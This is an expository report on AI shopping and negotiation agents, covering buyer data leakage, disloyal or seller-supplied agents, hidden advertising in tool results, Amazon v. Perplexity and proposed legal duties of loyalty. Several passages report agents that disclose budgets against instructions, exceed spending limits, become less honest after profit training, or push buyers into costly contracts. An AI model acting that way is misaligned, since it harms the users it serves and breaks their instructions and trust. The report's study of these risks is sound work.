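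Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to the agent cannot prevent this leak, and they propose changing how people delegate. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request before the seller sees it. The buyer's system could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can connect a conversation to one person. Each approach would reduce personalisation somewhat, and the researchers tested none of them. They also did not test whether an agent given a description would leak less if told to shop like an average customer, so their evidence does not fully support their claim about instructions.

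The agent in this experiment was loyal to the buyer and had no instructions to help the seller, but it still revealed the buyer's willingness to pay by shopping as that buyer would. The result is therefore a baseline for a disloyal agent, which could pass the description to the seller or ask the buyer more questions first. The proposed remedies assume that the seller is outside the buyer's system, so they do little for a buyer who types the description into the seller's own software.

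A series of offers can also reveal a buyer's limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium on a budget of $3,000. A cryptographic safeguard stops the insurer from learning the budget directly, but the agent makes large concessions early and then almost stops, so a sophisticated insurer can tell that the budget is close to $3,000. The paper's remedy is to add randomness to the offers.

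Sellers can train agents to look for signs of a buyer's willingness to pay. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers all opened with low bids for a product that cost the seller $18.75. Two never raised their bids. The trained seller sent its remaining messages to the third, whose hidden budget of $38.37 was the highest, and sold to that buyer. Before training, the seller had settled early, at close to cost, with a buyer who had a lower budget.

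### Whether sellers use what they learn

Alavi and Nozari did not measure how a leak affects the price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) come closest to doing so. They had pairs of agents running the same model haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and varied which agent knew the other's limit. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

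When neither agent knew the other's limit, the buyer received between 40 and 53 per cent of the available gain, depending on the model. When only the seller knew the other's limit, the buyer's share rose to between 58 and 70 per cent, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. For the camera, where the available gain was $200, the leak would have saved the buyer $30 to $36. The buyer did better because agents that had to guess the other's limit opened with extreme offers, while agents that knew it made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

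This is not much comfort to a buyer, because under the midpoint rule neither side could make the kind of final offer that hurts the buyer in the camera example. Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit also made it strike better deals and become less honest. And a seller who knows the buyer's limit hardly needs a language model, since a few lines of ordinary code could ask for $499 and reject anything lower.

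Erdogan and colleagues did include a final offer, because the last message in their negotiations could only accept or refuse. In one comparison, both agents knew either just that a profitable deal existed or each other's exact limits. The researchers scored the outcomes like this:

score = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain ÷ (total gain)²

An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. For the camera, a price of $450 would score 0.75 and a price of $490 would score 0.19. When each side learned the other's exact limit, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, which the researchers attributed to less balanced agreements, but GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The effect of disclosure depends heavily on the model. The score does not show whether buyers or sellers gained, and because both limits were disclosed, the test does not isolate the effect of a leak from the buyer.

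*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign that a leaked budget can raise the price. It tested nine models bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property at real retail prices. When the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, some buyers' agents paid more than retail. Often, the seller's agent had asked for the budget early on, the buyer's agent had disclosed it despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent had then moved its price towards that figure. The stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, did not overpay in this way.

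Buyers with generous budgets seemed to pay more even when the seller didn't know their budget. Agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer they could afford, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budget levels. Some of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below retail can only buy at a discount.

### Unequal agents and binding mistakes

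Zhu and colleagues also paired strong models with weak ones. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak agent earned 7 to 14 per cent less. These percentages may be a poor guide to ordinary shopping, because the average payment was about $1.4 million and most of that money must have gone on expensive property. The models are also old by now.

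Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then traded for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic secretly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

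For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

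A provider could disadvantage buyers by giving them a weaker model than it gives sellers, even if it doesn't steer buyers or leak their information. Buyers might not notice, and telling their agent to try harder might not help.

The stronger model was not especially discreet either. One buyer's agent, speaking as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request, announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65. (Every participant had received $100, so the announcement gave away less than it would elsewhere.)

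The agents could make binding deals, so their mistakes had consequences for their owners. One employee went to collect a snowboard his agent had bought and found it was the same model as the one he already owned. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, while the strongest models did so in 3 per cent or less. A human buyer might catch such an error before paying, but not if an agent with authority to pay has already closed the deal.

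Competition should protect the camera's buyer better than secrecy does. If another seller offers the same camera for $390, the first seller gains nothing by knowing that the buyer would pay $500. But this works only if the agent waits for the second offer. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), shopping agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time.

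When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute such losses to the agents' mistakes, since the agents served only the customer. A provider that also sells could exploit the agents' habit of favouring the first proposal by making its own arrive first.

### One firm on both sides

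Anthropic supplied every agent in Project Deal and had asked the participants about their prices, so it often knew both sides' figures. A firm that knows both sides' limits could find every deal that benefits both, without either having to reveal its limit to the other. For example, if the buyer would pay $500 and the seller would take $300, the firm could propose $400 at once.

The price the firm proposes may depend on how it earns its money. With a commission of 10 per cent, it makes $40 if the camera sells for $400 and $49.90 if it sells for $499. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but the firm might still favour the side that brings it more business, probably the shop, since shops sell cameras far more often than most people buy them. Estate agents who act for both parties face a similar conflict. Anthropic had no stake in the prices its employees paid in Project Deal, so the experiment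 cannot show how a firm with such a stake would behave.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had their own agent. The groups shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The single agent produced better group results in all four settings, which at first seems to favour using one agent. With Claude Opus 5, for example, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the computing budget, while the team achieved 30 per cent even though its members could message one another.

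The teams failed mostly at coordination. Agents in large teams often did nothing, and some overrode one another's choices. In the group orders, the relevant request had usually been sent to the agent placing the order, but often had not reached it by the time it ordered. Better instructions could let a team outperform a single agent. In the clinic, they raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

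The result from Paliskara and colleagues may not carry over to a sale, because they scored what the group achieved. In a sale, the group's gain is $200 whether the camera sells for $301 or $499, so a shared agent that always charged the buyer $499 would get a perfect score. A shared agent also has less coordination to improve when only two parties have to agree. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, separate agents reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time, so a shared agent could add very little beyond deciding how to split the gain.

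### Bots that large buyers supply

In some business purchasing, the buyer supplies the software instead, and the seller has to negotiate with it. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about 20 per cent of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Hiring people to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained, so Walmart used a chatbot from the company Pactum.

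In a pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers Walmart invited, against a target of 20 per cent. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, reports that Walmart saved 1.5 per cent and gained 35 more days to pay, on average. For a supplier that borrows at 8 per cent a year, waiting another 35 days costs about 0.8 per cent of the bill. These figures leave out whatever the suppliers received in return.

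About three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. This is some evidence they found it convenient, but Project Deal gives reason to doubt that people can tell from the experience whether they got a good price.

The suppliers were still in a better position than a shopper with a seller-supplied agent, because they knew that the chatbot worked for Walmart and they could keep their lowest price from it. The chatbot was more like a shop's openly commercial assistant than an agent that claims to act for the person it negotiates with.

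People are also less involved in these negotiations than before. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart now uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. They recommend that firms disclose their use of AI and what happens to the other party's data. Disclosing what happens to the data may matter more as providers grow. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. If several of them buy from the same supplier, a provider that combined their records could learn how much that supplier usually concedes. There is no evidence that Pactum does this.

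### Experiments still to run

No published experiment seems to have tested the camera buyer's situation directly. A researcher would have to give a buyer an agent supplied by the seller, let the seller read what the buyer tells it, and compare the price with what a loyal agent obtains. The seller would need the power to make a final offer, and a reason to use it. The researcher should also tell some buyers who supplied the agent, to see whether they then state a lower limit and what deals they lose by doing so.

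No one appears to have tested what happens when one firm supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agents and earns more when the price is higher. Project Deal had real buyers and a single supplier, but the supplier gained nothing from higher prices. A follow-up could use the same people and goods, paying the supplier a flat fee in the first round and a commission in the second.

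## What is known about AI shopping agents in use

Many shoppers use agents supplied by companies that sell goods or advertising. The main ones in December 2026 come from Amazon, Walmart, OpenAI and Google, and from individual shops that build an agent on an AI developer's model. Outsiders know a fair amount about what these agents can do and who pays for them, but much less about how they choose products.

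### Who supplies the agents and who pays

Amazon has two AI shopping agents. Alexa for Shopping, introduced in May 2026, recommends products in Amazon's own store. Buy for Me, introduced in April 2025, can complete a purchase on another brand's website without the customer visiting it, according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*. Amazon earns money by selling its own goods, charging outside sellers commissions and selling advertising. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports that Amazon has also started selling advertisements inside Rufus, its earlier assistant. Genasci Smith and colleagues noted that Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's products against others.

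Walmart's assistant, Sparky, suggests things to buy from Walmart. It is openly Walmart's, so a shopper can reasonably expect it to behave like shop staff.

OpenAI, which has no goods of its own to sell, is testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some users of the free version and the cheap "Go" plan. More expensive plans have none. According to the summary of OpenAI's documentation in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, the advertisements are labelled, appear apart from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers bid in an auction that favours relevance to the conversation, and they pay OpenAI when a user sees or clicks an advertisement, whether or not the user buys anything. In 2025 OpenAI also let users pay for some products within ChatGPT, but Marketplace Pulse reports that it has abandoned that checkout. Carrefour offers grocery shopping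 in ChatGPT but sends the finished basket to its own site for payment.

Google shows advertisements above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summaries in its search results. In May 2026 it announced Universal Cart, which gathers purchases from different shops in one place. It also announced changes to a technical standard that lets agents complete purchases on their own. Shopify, Etsy, Target and Walmart are among the companies that helped develop the standard.

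A shop can also build its own agent. Practical Ecommerce's *The Race to Own AI Shopping* describes designs that Anthropic released on 2 September 2026 for two kinds of agent that run on its model Claude. One serves customers. A shopper might ask for a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove for a weekend with two children, and the agent would search the shop's catalogue, choose items that go together and put them in the basket. The other serves the shop's staff and can, for example, recommend which products to discount to clear old stock. The designs require a person to approve significant changes by the staff agent. Nothing suggests that the two agents coordinate, but a shop could easily tell the customer agent which old stock the staff agent had identified.

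Total Retail describes tools ranging from assistants that wait for approval before buying to agents that buy within limits set in advance, such as a pair of trainers if the price drops below $150. Such a limit, like the $500 limit on the $450 purchase, does not stop the agent from passing over a cheaper shop. If the agent buys the wrong item or quantity, American rules on electronic payments do not clearly settle who bears the loss. The article, by two lawyers who advise businesses, warns that shops may end up paying for many of these mistakes. That would give shops a reason to reduce their own agents' errors, but not to make the agents look for lower prices.

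### Sparky's 35 per cent

The best-known figure about any of these agents comes from Walmart's chief executive, John Furner. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that he told investors on an earnings call in April that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35 per cent more than shoppers who did not. (Walmart normally reports its results in February, May, August and November, so the month may be wrong.) Owens and Law, who work for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, treat the difference as extra money that Sparky gets shoppers to spend, and they expect it to grow.

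The figure cannot show this, because shoppers decide for themselves whether to use Sparky. Suppose Walmart receives 900 orders of $100 from people doing a weekly shop and 1,100 orders of $50 from people who want one or two things. Sparky changes nobody's order, but it is more useful for a weekly shop, so its users place 400 of the large orders and 100 of the small ones. Their average order is then $90, which is 35 per cent more than everyone else's average of about $67.

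To measure Sparky's effect on spending, Walmart would have to offer it to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves spent, including customers who were offered Sparky but didn't use it. Walmart may have done this privately, since online shops often test new features this way. Even if Sparky did increase spending, that would not show that anyone was worse off. For example, a shopper whom Sparky reminds to buy charcoal for a barbecue spends more but avoids a second trip.

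Anthropic reports a 35 per cent rise in order value and a 60 per cent improvement in the share of visitors who buy at shops that use its agents, but Practical Ecommerce notes that the company does not name the retailers.

Tannenbaum reports better evidence from a separate randomised trial of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Tannenbaum has an interest in the result, however, through a company commercially associated with Javo. The trial randomly assigned visitors and covered 14.8 million visits to 100 websites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with no agent, with a margin of error from 5.1 to 14.9 per cent.

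The trial also compared Javo with a leading general-purpose model that had the same tools. Among visitors who engaged with the agent, Javo's purchase rate was 21.6 per cent higher. This comparison is less reliable because visitors chose whether to engage after they were randomly assigned, so the two agents may have engaged different kinds of people. The 10 per cent figure avoids this problem if it counts every visitor. That figure is the strongest sign so far that a seller's agent makes people spend more, but it measures the gain to shops, not to buyers.

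### Telling a chatbot to sell

Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* examines how general-purpose assistants behave when nobody has told them to sell. Tannenbaum took 12,178 English conversations with GPT models, from a collection that runs from April 2023 to July 2025, and picked out 279 opening messages that seemed to ask for advice on what to choose or buy. A phrase search of the first replies found wording such as "best option" in 63 of them, but no phrase that moves a purchase along, such as "add to cart". A stricter search for people who clearly meant to buy left 56 conversations, again with no such phrase in the first reply.

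More recent answers show much the same pattern. Tannenbaum's company tracks how AI models answer questions that matter to its customers' brands. When such a question contained a word like "buy" or "book", GPT-5.4 used a transaction phrase 9.5 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 14.3 per cent. Neither model used one when the question only asked for a recommendation.

Counting phrases is a crude method because it misses selling that is worded differently, such as a reply urging the user to get the blue one before Friday. The older conversations also predate OpenAI's tests of advertisements, and the method does not measure whether the advice favoured any brand. Still, the data are consistent with these assistants seldom pressing for a sale unless the user raises it.

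Tannenbaum then gave GPT-5-nano, a small model, five invented buying decisions, with the model acting once as a truthful assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. As a salesperson, it proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly chose the right product in three cases. It also offered to do things it had no tools for, such as shipping a cable, in four cases as a salesperson and two as an assistant. In one case, the buyer wanted an office but might outgrow it after six months. As an assistant, the model did not settle on an option. As a salesperson, it recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower.

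Five cases are only an illustration, and the difference in next steps could easily be due to chance. Still, the office example shows how a sales instruction could hurt a buyer without any instruction to mislead. Tannenbaum takes these results as support for separate, openly commercial merchant agents, but a company tied to a specially trained sales agent would also hope to find that an ordinary chatbot with a sales prompt makes errors.

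### What Amazon's assistant recommends

The largest outside study of Amazon's current assistant, Alexa for Shopping, was done for sellers who want the assistant to recommend their products. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s AI Recommends Products Your Search Rank Can’t Reach*, Autopilotbrand.com collected 12,810 recommendations from 1,963 searches that named no brand, in May and June 2026. Of these recommendations, 63.9 per cent were outside the first ten unpaid results for the same search, and 40.9 per cent did not appear on the visible results page. Only 14.3 per cent had a sponsored listing on that search. Marketplace Pulse concludes that a product's standing on the search page does not get it into the assistant's answer.

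The 14.3 per cent is hard to interpret. A product with a sponsored listing presumably appears on the results page, and 59.1 per cent of the recommended products did, so about a quarter of the recommended products on that page were sponsored there (14.3 ÷ 59.1). Whether that is a lot depends on what share of all the page's listings were sponsored. Sellers also tend to advertise products that already sell well, which an unbiased assistant might recommend anyway.

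Amazon's older voice assistant also often departed from the search ranking. It chose a single product for each request and put it in the customer's basket. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022) reports that in about 68 per cent of 1,000 requests, this product was not the first result of the same search on Amazon's website. The researchers saw this as possibly unfair to customers, because Amazon's own search had ranked another product as more relevant. Marketplace Pulse, by contrast, sees the newer assistant's independence from the ranking in 2026 as progress. Either view could be right, because departing from the ranking helps the buyer only if the chosen product is better or cheaper, and these figures don't show whether it was.

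The voice assistant's explanations were also of little help. When it called its choice "a top result", the product was the first result only 18.7 per cent of the time.

There is less evidence on whether Amazon's assistant, Rufus, favours Amazon's own brands. PPC Land's *Rufus shows 5 products, not 50* reports that Amazon Basics, the company's main house brand, made up only 0.6 per cent of the products Rufus recommended in a sample collected by the firm Amalytix. PPC Land takes this as evidence against the common belief that Rufus favours Amazon. But 0.6 per cent means little without knowing how many suitable products were Amazon's, since even a small share could be disproportionately large. Among 5,352 products examined in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), only 17, or 0.3 per cent, were Amazon's own. Those 17 received an average of 520 recommendations in the sponsored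 sections of other products' pages, compared with 46 in the unpaid sections. The two samples are not comparable, so these figures don't show whether Rufus recommends Amazon Basics disproportionately often.

Amazon's ordinary search results give some reason to suspect that its shopping assistant favours Amazon's own brands. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products, with an advantage 30 to 60 per cent as large as the one a sponsored product receives. Amazon has the same incentive to favour its brands in its assistant, but it is only an inference that it does so.

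### Advertisements that only the agent reads

Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit by Lurie and colleagues (2026), which found that ChatGPT displays advertisements below its answer and separate from it, as OpenAI promises. OpenAI also promises that the advertisements do not influence the answer, but this is much harder for an outside researcher to check by looking.

Pouryousef and colleagues studied advertisements that reach the agent before they reach any person. Many agents get outside information through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for calling tools on other companies' servers. A shopping tool might return ten kettles, one of them a paid placement. The user learns about the payment only if the tool's results disclose it and the agent includes it in its answer.

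In November 2026 the researchers contacted 332,130 public addresses for such servers. About 101,000 answered without requiring a login, and the researchers sent requests to tools that seemed safe to call because they only look things up. The researchers then used language models to check whether the replies and tool descriptions contained advertising. They found advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57 per cent of those that answered.

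This figure is reassuring for now, but it is a minimum because almost 160,000 other addresses required a login. It also doesn't show how many people use each server, and a single popular shopping tool could matter more than hundreds of obscure ones. The researchers also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, which suggests that many companies expect the business to grow.

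On about half of the 226 servers that returned advertisements, the operator had inserted them itself. Most of these were links that earn the operator a commission. Such a link does not prove steering, because the operator may have chosen the product honestly and added the link afterwards. But the tools often changed their advertisements when a request showed an intention to buy, while disclosing no more than before. Some 42 per cent of the advertisements carried no label, advertiser's name or other sign of what they were, and about 65 per cent of the links hid where they led. The researchers propose that tools attach this information to each item in a standard form, so that an app can show it to the user whatever the agent writes. (One of the four works at Google, which has an obvious stake in any standard for advertising.)

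A shopper's own agent can therefore pass on a paid recommendation without detecting that it is paid. The study examined only the servers' replies, so it does not show how often this happens or whether it changes what people buy.

### Whether a shopper may bring another agent

Using an outside agent on Amazon is also a legal question. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop through the customer's Amazon account. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf on 31 October 2025, accuses the company of entering the store covertly and refusing to be open about its agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

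Amazon argued that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. Amazon also complained that visits by AI agents force it to filter out false advertising views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon's complaint about advertising gives this some support, since an advertiser gains little from a page that only software reads, but its privacy concerns could still be genuine.

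On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site while the case between the two companies continued. She found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order later that month and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal law against hacking applies to someone who does so without authorisation. When a customer asks for an item, Comet takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to follow on the site. Perplexity never communicates with Amazon's servers directly. The judges therefore held that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the agent as a tool, and that a similar Californian law would probably not help Amazon either. Perplexity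 had compared its agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also likened it to an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges did not need to choose between the two comparisons.

The judges also considered whether Amazon would suffer serious harm without the ban. Amazon argued in part that Perplexity's agent might not find customers the best price or product. The judges thought this evidence weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice". EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision.

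The ruling gives outside agents limited protection. It was a preliminary judgment about two anti-hacking laws, and it left Amazon free to sue for breach of contract. It also depended on how Comet works. If an agent runs in its provider's data centre and connects to Amazon directly, a court might treat the provider as the one accessing Amazon. The agent advocate that Kapoor and colleagues propose would probably be safer from an anti-hacking claim on the buyer's own hardware than in a private cloud.

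Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its servers behave.

By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's objections: Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, and had refused to remove Amazon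 from the service. Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon holds that software that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. By that standard, a brand should also be able to refuse Amazon's Buy for Me.

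If Amazon succeeds in keeping out other companies' agents, customers can still shop there themselves, but they can delegate the job only to Amazon. The company would also have less reason to keep its own agent loyal to customers, because those who distrusted it could not use another one there. Letting in every outside agent would not guarantee loyalty either, since some could come from companies such as Meta that depend on advertising. But a customer with two agents could at least compare their recommendations. Even Amazon's most reasonable demand, that agents identify themselves, has a drawback for that customer, because it makes outside agents much easier to block.

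## Legal texts and proposals on a duty of loyalty

A customer who can use only the store's own agent has to trust it. People who hire human agents face a similar problem, and courts developed rules to protect them. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard American summary of those rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published it in 2006. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it does not bind them.

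### What a human agent owes

Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An agent may not use the position to gain a material benefit from a third party (8.02), deal with the principal as an opposing party or on behalf of one (8.03), or use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes (8.05). The principal can consent to any of these, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts (8.06).

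Riedl and Desai illustrate the rule on profits with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. This breaks the rule even though the principal has paid no more than expected. A secret commission on the $450 purchase would also break it, as would one from the $425 seller, although the user would then have got the lowest price.

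But loyalty does not always require the lowest price. In another of their examples, a principal lets an agent spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent pays UPS $95, although the Postal Service charges $75. Given recent problems with the mail, this is probably a reasonable choice. The choice would be disloyal if the agent made it in return for a secret payment, so a court has to consider the agent's reasons as well as the price.

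It is hard to judge an agent by results alone. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (Sitkoff, 2013) gives the example of a homeowner whose estate agent finds no buyer. The homeowner can rarely tell whether the agent made too little effort, the asking price was too high or the market was weak.

According to the National Association of Realtors, the trade body for American estate agents, a broker's duty of loyalty rules out working for anyone whose interests are adverse to the client's. Most American states nevertheless allow dual agency, in which one agent represents both the buyer and the seller of a house, if both give informed consent, though a few forbid it. Owens and Law's conclusion that one agent cannot represent both sides is therefore too strong.

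Suppose a seller would accept $380,000 for a house and a buyer would pay $420,000. An agent working only for the buyer would try to find out the seller's figure and use it. An agent working for both usually has to keep each side's figure from the other, and so can hardly push for a better price for either. A dual agent may also earn more from a lower sale price. If each side's agent earns 3 per cent, a dual agent collects both commissions, making $24,000 by selling the house to their own client for $400,000 but only $12,150 by selling it to another agent's client for $405,000. A seller who agrees to dual agency without being told about this incentive has not given meaningful informed consent.

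### Why software and its suppliers fall outside

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship that arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to anything and, unlike a human agent, is not deterred by the threat of liability. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that software has no assets to pay damages, and that the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. Similar reasoning in the Perplexity case helped shoppers use an agent of their choice on Amazon, but software treated as an instrument owes its user no duty of loyalty.

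The companies behind the software can make agreements and pay damages, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose the duty on them, because agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. This argument is strong for developers, who may never deal with the user, but less conclusive for deployers. Clients control their lawyers rather loosely, mainly by setting goals and being free to dismiss them, and a shopper has similar power over a shopping service. A court might therefore impose the duty on deployers, but shoppers could not count on it.

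Calling a product an "agent" does not make its provider an agent in law. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) contrasts the legal meaning with a broader one that covers anyone who performs a service with some discretion, including garage mechanics and architects. An agent in law has the power to affect the principal's legal relations, for example by creating obligations. By that test, software that orders printer ink does a job much closer to a legal agent's than software that only recommends a tablet.

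### Four obligations for developers and deployers

Since they don't expect courts to act, Genasci Smith and colleagues ask Congress to impose a duty of loyalty by statute. Their brief, which Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI published in August 2026, would place it on developers and deployers and divide it into at least four obligations:

- They should disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
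- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
- They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- They should obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The ban on steering depends heavily on the word "materially". The $450 buyer pays about 6 per cent more than necessary, and the brief gives no threshold for deciding whether that is material. Courts would have to set one, and providers would have reason to keep each overcharge just below it.

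The obligation on data is clearer. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and the brief applies the same principle to a company that collects competitive intelligence from its users' purchases. The obligation would also prevent a seller from using the $500 limit that the camera buyer typed into the seller's agent. But a buyer can consent to other uses, and carelessly accepting a long set of terms could remove much of this protection unless courts enforced the requirement that consent be "informed".

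The proposal takes its structure from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main American law on company pensions. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary, and so owes a duty of loyalty, only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. For example, an employer is a fiduciary when it manages the pension fund's money, but not when it decides how generous the pension will be. Under the proposal, Amazon would similarly owe its customers loyalty when its agent chose products for them, but not when it set prices in its own store.

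This keeps the duty narrow, but a store could steer its agent with "Overall Pick" badges and then argue that badges are part of running a store, and so outside the task its customer delegated. A statute would need to cover information that the provider creates for its own agent to read.

The duty would also start in sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance, so it would not initially cover someone buying a phonograph. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could enforce it, because users would not see the breaches and would usually lose little from each one. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including financial damage and major departures from a user's instructions. This reporting should reveal errors, but a company that deliberately steers users is unlikely to report itself.

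### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's office published the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft combines a duty of loyalty with a right to use outside agents. Online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let users appoint an agent, and give that agent access on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC.

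The draft uses the term "custodial user agent" for software that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. It forbids such an agent to act in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this clause does not cover a commission paid to the software's provider, because the software itself receives nothing. Other clauses would probably cover it, since they forbid foreseeable harm to the user and conduct inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

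Agents would also have to act with ordinary care and protect users' data, which nobody could sell or use for advertising or profiling. Agents could not pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Users could not waive any of these duties, whatever terms they accepted.

The ban on waivers makes the draft stricter than the law for human agents, but in one respect it is more lenient, because it forbids only benefits that come at the user's expense. Three versions of the $425 and $450 offers show how the texts would probably apply:

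| What the agent does | Human agent under the Restatement | Stanford proposal | Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at $425 and takes a secret commission from that seller | Breach | Breach, because the commission is secret | Probably no breach, because the user loses nothing |
| Buys at $450 and takes a secret commission from that seller | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Buys at $450 after the user, fully informed, agreed that it could favour sellers who pay | Probably no breach | Breach if $25 is material | Probably a breach, because users cannot waive the duty |

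Users could ask for a record of the actions an agent had taken for them. Buying at $450 is an action, but passing over a $425 offer may not be, so the record could omit the cheaper offer, which the user needs to know about. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted as it did. Goodman also warns that an agent's honest mistake about what its user wants may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing.

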